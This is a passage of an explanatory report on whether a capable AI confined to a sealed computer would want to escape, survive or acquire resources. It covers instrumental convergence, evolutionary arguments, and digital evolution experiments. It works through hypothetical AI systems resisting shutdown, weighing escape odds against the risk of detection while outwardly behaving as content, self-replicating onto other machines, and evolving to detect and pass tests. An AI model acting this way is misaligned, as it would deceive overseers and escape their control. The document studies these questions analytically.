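# Would a Capable AI Be Content in a Confined Computing Environment? Survival, Growth and Machine Motivation

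## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system's confined environment consists of the computers, memory, power and outside connections that its operators have authorised it to use. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether a highly capable system would have any reason to want more. Some expect almost any capable system to seek more hardware, more energy and protection against shutdown, unless its designers take care to prevent this. Others think the urge to survive and grow belongs to living things, which evolved it, and see no reason to expect it in software.

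A small case makes the disagreement easier to handle. Imagine a very capable system on a single sealed computer. Its memory and power supply are fixed and it has no network. It is superb at mathematics, and it comes in three versions:

- The one-theorem machine wants a proof of one particular theorem.
- The many-theorem machine wants as many theorems proved as possible.
- The on-request machine proves whatever its users ask for and has no goal between requests.

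"Wants" means only that the system picks its actions by how well they serve some goal, as a chess program picks moves that lead to a win.

The many-theorem machine seems to have a reason to leave its confined environment, because more processors would let it prove more theorems and no number of proofs would complete its goal.

How much the one-theorem machine would gain from more computing power depends on the theorem. If the sealed computer can finish the proof within days, a second computer adds very little, but if the theorem is hard, extra computers could help much more. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) retells a thought experiment credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine of this kind sets out to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into a computer. A machine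 might also keep using resources after it has reached its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and noted that it might keep using extra resources to recheck its count if checking had no downside.

While idle, the on-request machine has no goal that would give it a reason to leave. During a request, it takes on the goal of that request. It becomes a one-theorem machine for an hour if told to "prove this lemma", or a many-theorem machine until somebody stops it if told to "prove as many as you can". Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), places today's language models in roughly this category. He calls them "allotelic", from the Greek for "other" and "goal", because their aims come from a user's prompt. If the electricity failed, he writes, such a system would stop and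 do nothing to restore its power.

### Three senses of "contented"

It is easy to say that one of these machines is or is not content and to mean quite different things by it.

Calling a machine "content" could mean that it does not act to leave. An operator can check this by watching, but the behavior is a poor guide to the machine's motives. A machine that stays may have no information that an outside exists. It may also have found no way out, or have found one and rated the attempt as too risky. Conversely, a system trained on human writing might begin an escape because stories about computers so often contain one, even if it has no goal that escaping would serve.

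"Contented" could also mean that the machine has no reason to leave, because none of its goals would be better served if it left or if its environment grew. This report uses the word in that sense from here on. Calling a machine contented is therefore a claim about its motives, and its behavior is evidence for or against that claim. Behavior is often the only evidence, because nobody can yet inspect a system's reasons directly.

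Being content can also mean feeling satisfied. Heylighen argues that language models have no such feelings. On his account, a feeling registers how events affect the continuation of one's own life, as pain registers damage. A prompt neither threatens nor sustains a language model, so the model has preferences among possible answers but nothing for a good or bad feeling to be about. He mentions, however, that the biologist Richard Dawkins seems to have come to think his chatbot is conscious. We can examine a machine's motives without settling whether it has feelings. A many-theorem machine would prove more theorems with more processors even if it felt nothing, and a machine that felt blissful might still have a goal that required more hardware than it had.

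### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans a route to cover the whole floor is a simple example. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. When the many-theorem machine deletes old files to make room for a long calculation, producing proofs is its final goal and freeing memory is an instrumental one.

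Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. People who find AI takeover implausible often start from the same premise. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* treats intelligence as a means that can serve whatever goals people set for it. The two sides disagree about what an intelligent system would do in pursuit of its goal. Heylighen is an exception because he rejects the thesis for language models. He argues that they learn human values and knowledge from the same text, so their intelligence and values are not independent.

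In this report, a drive is any standing tendency to pursue something across many situations, whatever produces it. A machine that looks for spare memory in every task it receives has a drive in this sense, whether or not it feels an inner urge. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it; they file because not filing causes trouble.

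A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For the many-theorem machine the number could simply be the count of theorems proved. For the one-theorem machine it could be 1 if the proof exists and 0 if it does not. Since agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, they need an average: expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A plan with an even chance of ten theorems or none has an expected utility of five. In symbols, for an action *a* and its possible outcomes *o*,

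$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *P* is the probability of the outcome given the action and *U* its utility. Real systems are messier than this. Heylighen goes so far as to say that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the open world, because the number of interacting outcomes explodes. For the sealed machine, though, the arithmetic is easy, and it separates two things that are easy to confuse: having a reason to be outside, and having a reason to try to get there.

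Suppose the many-theorem machine expects to prove 1,000 theorems if it stays and 1,000,000 if it gains control of a large network of computers (the numbers are invented). It then has a reason to want to leave. But suppose too that if its operators catch it trying, they will wipe it before it has proved anything. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected yield is *p* × 1,000,000 theorems, which is better than staying only if *p* is above one in a thousand. At one in ten thousand, the expected yield is 100 theorems, so the machine stays and behaves exactly as a contented machine would, even though it isn't contented. At one in a hundred, the expected yield is 10,000 theorems, so it tries to leave.

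If the one-theorem machine has a 99% chance of finding its proof on its own computer and a 99.9% chance with the network, it too would be better off outside, by 0.009. But if the operators would also wipe this machine after a failed escape, it would need a better than 99% chance of escaping for an attempt to make sense. Once the proof exists and the machine is certain of it, its utility is 1 wherever it runs, so it has no reason to leave or to stay. A machine that is contented in this sense may be merely indifferent to where it runs, not attached to its computer.

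### How a language model becomes an agent

Nobody has built the sealed theorem-prover. The systems that people now worry about are mostly language models, and how developers make them bears on what they could want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections, works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is to predict missing or following words. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of what people have written, including what they have written about wanting to live. Post-training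 then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen datasets. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, and the reward can come from people's preferences among answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. After that, as Heylighen notes, the weights are usually frozen. During a conversation, the model keeps a record of what it and the user have written so far, but it learns nothing lasting from the exchange.

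So far this is an on-request machine. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software called scaffolding. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command, until the task is finished or someone stops it. This loop lets a model plan several steps ahead, pursue a goal and act on the world outside the conversation. On the sealed computer, the commands could only reach the computer's own files and programs. Most deployed agents can reach more than that. Scaffolding can also blur the line between the three machines. If the software issues a new request whenever the last one ends, the idle time in which an on-request machine wants nothing shrinks towards zero, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

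### Where a drive to grow might come from

Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would want. We could know what goals its designers successfully built in, know what motives it inherited from a human if it was made by copying a human brain, or work out what almost any goal would require. Since he wrote, a looser kind of inheritance has become the usual case, because language models learn from large amounts of human writing.

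The debate centres on three possible sources of a drive to survive and grow. The first is natural selection, which gave animals such drives because those that kept themselves alive and multiplied left more descendants. The second is means-end reasoning, which might give them to anything with a goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that this reason lasts only as long as staying active helps with the goal, so a program whose only purpose is to win one game has it only during that game. The third is training, which might plant a drive in a language model through the human writing it learns from or the behaviour its developers reward. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*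 (2025) reports that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models. Its explanation is that the models had no self and were recombining traces of how people talk about survival.

Which of these is right may not matter for judging the danger. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the danger comes from a machine securing resources, whatever its reason for doing so. Knowing that the machine feels no greed would be little help to someone in its way. But an operator who has to predict what the sealed machine will do next needs to know the source of its motivation, because each candidate leads to a different prediction.

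If only natural selection produces drives to survive and grow, all three machines stay where they are, because none of them descends from ancestors that competed to stay alive. This includes the many-theorem machine, even though it has a million proofs to gain. On this view, the operator should start to worry if programs on the computer begin to copy themselves with small variations and compete for memory.

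If means-end reasoning is enough to make a machine look for an exit, whether it does so depends on its goal. The many-theorem machine looks for an exit and uses it once the odds are good. The one-theorem machine has a reason to look only while its proof is in doubt, and the on-request machine only during a request that its hardware cannot handle. A different goal could eliminate the behaviour, but greater intelligence makes it more likely because, as Bostrom observed, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons.

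If training is the source, the operator can infer much less from the goal. Two machines with the same theorem to prove could behave differently because their developers trained them on different text or rewarded different habits. An on-request machine might plead against shutdown even with no work outstanding, and might stop pleading when somebody rewords the prompt. Further training would be a more promising way to change this behavior than changing the task, which would be unreliable.

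The most revealing cases are therefore those in which a machine's behaviour is not what its goal would predict. If a one-theorem machine has its proof, has no doubts about it, and still looks for a network connection, means-end reasoning from that goal cannot explain the search, but training might. If a many-theorem machine knows of a safe exit and understands what lies beyond it, yet stays where it is and goes on proving theorems, then either something in its training holds it back or the means-end account is missing a step.

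The sources can also work together, as when training supplies a goal and reasoning works out what that goal requires. Selection and training are not sharply distinct either. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that underlies evolution, with successful responses strengthened and unsuccessful ones eliminated. On his account, it strengthens responses that are useful to the people who give the feedback. A response can therefore be strengthened without doing anything to keep the computer running.

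## Whether drives to survive and grow come from natural selection

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in Scientific American that AI would not want to take over the world because it never had to evolve. Among our primate ancestors, they wrote, intelligence helped individuals to win dominance, so we tend to assume that one brings the other. They thought intelligence no more produces an urge to dominate than horns do. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued along similar lines, and Heylighen has since worked out the biology in more detail. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

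1. Living things strive to survive, grow and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
2. AI systems are not products of natural selection.
3. So AI systems will lack these drives.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that AI systems are not subject to natural selection. The claim about living things also needs some correction, and the conclusion would not follow even if both claims were true.

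### Why organisms strive

Heylighen begins by contrasting organisms with things that don't strive. When a drought stops a river, the river does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to a water hole, and a plant will push its roots deeper. He traces the difference to autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An organism is a network of processes that keeps rebuilding its own parts, from proteins and membranes to whole organs, and it dies if the rebuilding stops.

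An organism needs energy and material to rebuild itself, so it has to take in food, oxygen or sunlight, extract what it can use and expel the rest. Heylighen calls its existence precarious because a disturbance or shortage can easily interrupt the process that keeps it alive. But precariousness alone does not produce striving. A flame also needs a constant supply of fuel, yet it does not seek fuel out. Something external, such as gravity or a chemical gradient, drives the flow in a flame or a river. In organisms, Heylighen says, evolution refined that external push into an internal drive to maintain, repair and reproduce, because the lineages that failed at this died out.

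The drive then has to steer behaviour. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it has inherited a sense of taste that detects likely poisons before they kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they eliminate bad actions before natural selection can eliminate the animal. A swimming bacterium has a very simple one: it changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer or the poison gets stronger. Selectors that evolved later let animals anticipate danger earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and memory let it walk around the thorn bush. Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms are layers of local checks, each on one aspect of the situation, and never add up to a single utility function.

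Heylighen calls AI systems "allopoietic", meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A language model produces answers, which do not rebuild its chips. A data centre consumes electricity and sheds heat, but its staff and equipment manage both, and the power supply plays no part in the model's decisions. Users have selected AI systems for usefulness, and Heylighen expects this to make the systems submissive and flattering rather than domineering. A robot body would not change his view, because a robot is mostly inert material that needs only a charged battery.

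He conflates two differences, that organisms rebuild themselves and that they have a history of natural selection. The example of the flame suggests that the drive to survive comes from natural selection, since a flame depends on a constant flow but does nothing to protect it. If so, a program that never rebuilt a chip could acquire the drive once its ancestors had competed for long enough, even with technicians looking after its electricity. The argument then depends on whether AI systems have such ancestors.

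### What selection favours

The claim that selection favours things that strive to survive is only roughly true. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin and dies, normally without having had offspring. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their home rivers, spawn once and die within weeks. It is hard to see how either trait could have evolved if selection favoured the survival of each individual.

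Biologists resolve the puzzle by counting copies of genes. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, follow Richard Dawkins in pointing out that bodies are too short-lived for selection to preserve them, while stretches of DNA persist as copies over many generations. A gene can therefore spread by making its bearer help relatives who carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. A gene for helping tends to spread if

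$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring its relatives gain, and *r* is how closely they are related, which is one half for full siblings. An animal that would have raised two young can "afford" to die if its death lets its siblings raise more than four extra. Boudry and Friederich accordingly treat an instinct for self-preservation as something that pays in nearly all circumstances, with suicidal insects and self-sacrificing parents as well-understood exceptions. The salmon needs no relatives to explain it. A fish with little chance of making the journey twice leaves more young if it spends everything on one spawning.

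What selection rewards is also different from what an animal wants. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, calls reproduction the "primary terminal goal" of humans. That is a fair description of what selection rewarded in our ancestors, but plenty of people want no children. We inherited Campbell's selectors: hunger, fear, lust and a dislike of bitter things. In the conditions our ancestors lived in, these led them to survive and reproduce without needing to aim at either.

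Selection on AI systems could separate individual survival from the spread of a lineage even more sharply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that the running copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can hit all of them at once. To deal with this it adopts a model by Brennan and Lo in which each individual takes action *a* with an inherited probability *f* and otherwise takes action *b*. How many offspring each action yields depends on the state of the world, which is the same for everyone: state 1 with probability *p*, state 2 otherwise. In a large population, the long-run growth rate of a type is

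$$\alpha(f)=p\,\ln\big(f x_{a1}+(1-f)x_{b1}\big)+(1-p)\,\ln\big(f x_{a2}+(1-f)x_{b2}\big)$$

where $x_{a1}$ is the number of offspring from action *a* in state 1, and so on. Selection favours the type for which this is highest.

Suppose that copies of an AI system can run in a northern or a southern data centre, and that in every generation exactly one of the two fails, destroying every copy in it. The northern centre survives three times out of four, and each surviving copy leaves three copies in the next generation. A copy that cared about its own survival would always choose the north, but if every copy did so, the lineage would die out the first time the north failed. Long-run growth is fastest, at about 70% per generation, when a quarter of the copies go south, even though each of those copies will probably be destroyed.

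If selection did act on AI systems, it would favour whatever traits helped the design spread. A copy might not resist being shut down as long as other copies were running, but it would still be dangerous to let onto a network, where it could spread. An operator who tested for a survival instinct by threatening to switch off one copy could easily miss this tendency.

The link between selection and dominance is even weaker. Zador and LeCun note that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans are largely solitary, and only the males compete. They take this as evidence that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. All these animals evolved by natural selection, so the same examples also count against Heylighen's broader claim that evolved systems typically desire domination.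 Whether selection favours dominance depends on what an animal stands to gain by fighting.

### Whether AI development counts as natural selection

Zador and LeCun simply stated that AI systems had not passed through "the crucible of natural selection". Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that such systems are heading into it. He relied on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

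- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention).
- Different variants leave different numbers of copies (differential fitness).

The list does not refer to DNA, or even to life. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), biologists and philosophers generally accept the list as a reasonable summary of evolution by natural selection, although some dispute how generally it applies, mostly because of the role of chance.

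Hendrycks thinks AI development will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users will want different agents, which gives variation. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse architectures and datasets that worked before, which gives heredity. Some systems will attract more users and imitators than others, which gives differential fitness. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of the same process outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users as the web changed, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

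He also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When copies are exact, it reduces to

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

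Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness guarantee that some trait will spread, but they don't determine which one. For example, half of a population of 100 AI agents might resist deletion. If each resister leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the next generation contains 150 resisters out of 200, and their share rises from 50% to 75%. If operators do the copying instead and prefer agents that accept deletion, making three copies of each of those and one of each resister, the resisters' share falls from 50% to 25%. All three conditions are met in both cases.

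Hendrycks therefore needs another reason to expect the first outcome, and he points to competition between companies. He argues that a company that orders its agent never to break the law will sometimes lose to one that tells its agent not to get caught. Companies will also hand over more decisions to AI, because checking its work takes time and rivals won't wait. Eventually AI systems will design their successors. A generation might then last minutes, so millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

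Hendrycks calls the result "selfishness", by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in this sense. This kind of selfishness doesn't require a motive. In his browser example, Chrome spread at the expense of Internet Explorer and meets all three conditions for natural selection, but nobody thinks it wants to avoid being deleted. Where Hendrycks does predict that agents will protect themselves, he relies on means-end reasoning, which would apply equally to an agent with no evolutionary history.

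### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal sense of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for predicting which traits will spread. The two outcomes for the 100 agents support their view.

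In a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, evolution comes in degrees. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how gradually success changes as their design changes, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Most computer viruses are near the edge of this space because they multiply without mutating. Empires are too, because they grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce.

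AI development also differs greatly from evolution in the wild. Companies borrow techniques from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers replace whole designs instead of making small random changes. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, engineers have some idea of what a change will do and then decide which systems to keep. They write that a system like GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

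Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, since breeders have selected many kinds for meekness and obedience. When a dog attacked people, breeders often killed it or kept it from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is nearly the reverse of selfishness. But some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that an army could domesticate a very lethal AI.

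Competition between companies might still produce AI systems with traits that no single developer wanted. Critics of this argument point to aviation, which became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and to nuclear power, where regulation made reactors safer over decades. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. These cases show that competition doesn't always reduce safety, but they are less similar to Hendrycks's example of an agent that breaks the law. Airline passengers have good reason to pay for safety because they are on board when a plane crashes, whereas a company may profit from an agent that secretly breaks rules at other people's expense. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Much of the pressure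 to make it safer came from regulators.

### Whether breeders can keep control

In 2026 the dispute moved to the journal *PNAS*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. Boudry observed in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this is close to the contrast he and Friederich draw between domestication and blind evolution. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how reliable breeding is and how near we are to losing control of it.

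The biologists' best point is probably the one in a news item from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers and dog breeders selected for traits that left their control over reproduction intact. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, did not make them better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a system with more of it may be harder to control. No breeder has tried to produce a dog cleverer than its owner, so the comparison with dogs offers little reassurance about AI.

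Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and temperament for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is true, but he and Friederich had already conceded that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. They also expect developers to build AI systems with "situational awareness", meaning systems that understand what they are and how people trained them. Unlike a potato, such a system might recognise that it is being tested and work out what its developers want to see.

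They reply that an AI that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the source, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This answers Hendrycks, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out an AI that became deceptive in some other way.

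Boudry goes further in the later essay and denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings spreads its genes if the trick works, whereas a deployed model, he argues, gains no copies by fooling anyone. That seems right for a single conversation, but it is less convincing for training, where developers strengthen whatever earned a reward, including answers that only appeared good. For example, developers rewarded responses that people liked and so, on Heylighen's account, selected for sycophancy. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders changed a breed without intending to. Sycophancy is far from a drive to survive, but it shows that developers can control which systems get copied without controlling which traits spread.

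### Programs that copy themselves

Digital evolution experiments show what selection can do inside a computer when no person chooses which programs survive. The ecologist Thomas Ray built a well-known example, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer. Random errors supplied variation. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Shorter programs soon appeared, since they took less time to copy. Parasites about 45 instructions long also appeared, which had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved.

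Müller and colleagues draw on decades of such experiments. The NESS (2026), a blog on science and scepticism, quotes their conclusion that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception". Tierra fits this description, although its programs had no motives. A program of 45 instructions doesn't represent the memory it occupies or choose actions based on their expected results. Tierra's programs filled their confined environment because the variants that copied themselves faster became common. They never left it because their instructions worked only on the simulated machine.

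Charles Ofria found out how hard it can be to act as a breeder in a similar system called Avida. To stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

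Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity doesn't apply here, because the programs evolved to pass the test without having any selfish aim to conceal. But Ofria's programs copied themselves and he could only delete some of them, whereas commercial AI developers decide which models get copied. Selection by developers would favour models that do well in tests, and what the models did afterwards would matter only if it affected how many successors they had.

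Boudry and Friederich's reassurance does not cover AI systems that copy themselves without supervision. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. If such systems also varied and competed for processors and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to strive for dominance and resist shutdown aggressively. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and only the winners get to make more robots.

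Müller and colleagues think the first step is already possible. They cite experiments in which language-model systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. They add that none of this is yet a product of evolution. An exact copy of a model's frozen weights introduces no variation, so a thousand such copies would resemble the computer viruses at the edge of Godfrey-Smith's space. Selection would require the copies to differ in ways that they pass on, perhaps because they retrained their successors or gave them different instructions, and these differences would have to affect how many further copies they left. The sealed computer would also have little room for this, because a second large model would have to share the first one's memory and processors.

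Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but doubt that regulators can use it until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. Although sceptical, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Even feral systems might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suspect that intelligent AIs would plan their own successors rather than rely on chance mutations and competition. They would need a goal to guide the design, and blind selection would not have supplied it. Whether their planning is reassuring depends on what that goal is.

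### When no selection has taken place

Even if developers keep full control over copying and no AI system ever goes feral, Zador and LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow. The absence of one cause rules out an effect only if nothing else can produce it. Aeroplanes, for example, can fly even though they didn't evolve by natural selection as birds did.

Zador and LeCun wrote that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". This wording is more careful than their conclusion, because it leaves room for the other two sources, training and means-end reasoning. When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he said, without appealing to evolution, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it needs to survive. Boudry and Friederich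 mention this argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that no real computer could carry out the calculations it presupposes.

Boudry tries to close the gap by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". The goals of evolved creatures, he writes, are bundles of non-negotiable drives tied to a sense of self. The goals of digital systems are narrow, depend on context and include no desire for self-preservation. This account fits a machine that works only on request, and it gives a reason to doubt that a machine would value survival for its own sake. But a machine that aims to prove many theorems would prove fewer if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a sense of self.

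## Survival and expansion as means to other goals

A machine could have a reason to stay switched on without valuing its own survival, because being switched off would stop it from pursuing its other goals. Omohundro made the best-known early case for this in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An earlier speaker, on the ethics of military robots, had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

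A later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), gives the chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot therefore has a reason to stay plugged in, even if nobody programmed it to fear anything. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal. A robot that cares only about chess also has no reason to care whose resources it takes.

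His argument that the robot would protect its goals is less obvious. A capable enough system could rewrite its own software, and a careless rewrite might change what it wants. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, everything it does from then on is a disaster, so it should have guarded that goal beforehand. He allowed three exceptions:

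- The utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its own stored utility function reads zero.
- The utility function might take up so much storage that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile.
- The agent might gain by adopting a taste for revenge and letting its rivals see it, because this would deter them from attacking.

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form four years later. His orthogonality thesis leaves open what a superintelligent agent would want. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which he thought was compatible with even very odd preferences. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could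 still be brilliant at planning how to get what he prefers.

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things, such as survival and resources, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom was more guarded about survival than Omohundro. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and the agent could still help achieve it. Software that can copy itself also need not care about any particular copy, as long as another continues the work.

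The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that even a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay alive, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But that reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, and how far the robot would go to stay alive depends on what else it cares about. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes a similar example from the AI textbook that Russell co-wrote, in which a chess machine might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power. This behavior would follow logically from making winning the machine's "sole objective", so the example depends heavily on the machine having no other goals.

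### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The system is an agent.
2. It has final goals about the world.
3. More time and resources would raise its chances of achieving them.
4. It recognises this.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.
6. So it will try to stay switched on and to acquire more resources.

Critics have disputed every premise. Some of their objections are much stronger against expansion than against survival, and some apply to chess programs but not to the agents that companies now sell.

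### Can a tool turn into an agent?

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that, contrary to a common worry, a narrow program cannot become a general agent merely by getting better at its job. It calls a desire "productive" to the extent that the desire can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, when the rabbit learns that there is salad nearby, hunger gives it a new desire to eat the salad. The chess program AlphaZero only "desires" to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which can only give it desires to make particular moves. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

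On this account, learning cannot create new desires by itself. Looking out of the window, for example, can correct someone's belief about rain but cannot make them want it. New desires have to come from old ones or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero could therefore keep improving at chess forever without developing a desire for electricity.

This seems right about AlphaZero, but it is much less reassuring about language-model agents, which are open to many outside influences. Training changes what they are disposed to do, and a user can supply a very productive desire in one sentence, such as "make my business grow". The same paper describes an imaginary machine, Iron Ore AI, which starts out with little intelligence but has the broad goal of producing pig iron. As it gets smarter, it learns that there is ore under people's houses. The paper calls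 building such a machine reckless and unlikely to happen by mistake. But developers now build agents on purpose, so building one would not require a mistake.

A real agent might also differ from the expected-utility maximiser in the argument. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would converge on this design because other designs waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, paying for petrol and never ending up better off. Bostrom was less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency. He pointed out that an agent with incoherent probabilities loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet, and that it may save a lot of effort by staying incoherent.

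I don't think much hangs on this.

The argument that survival is a means to other goals requires an agent that acts on what it expects to serve its goals, which is a weaker requirement than perfectly consistent preferences. People with very inconsistent preferences still recognize that they can't finish writing a novel if they die halfway through.

### Goals that reach outside the program

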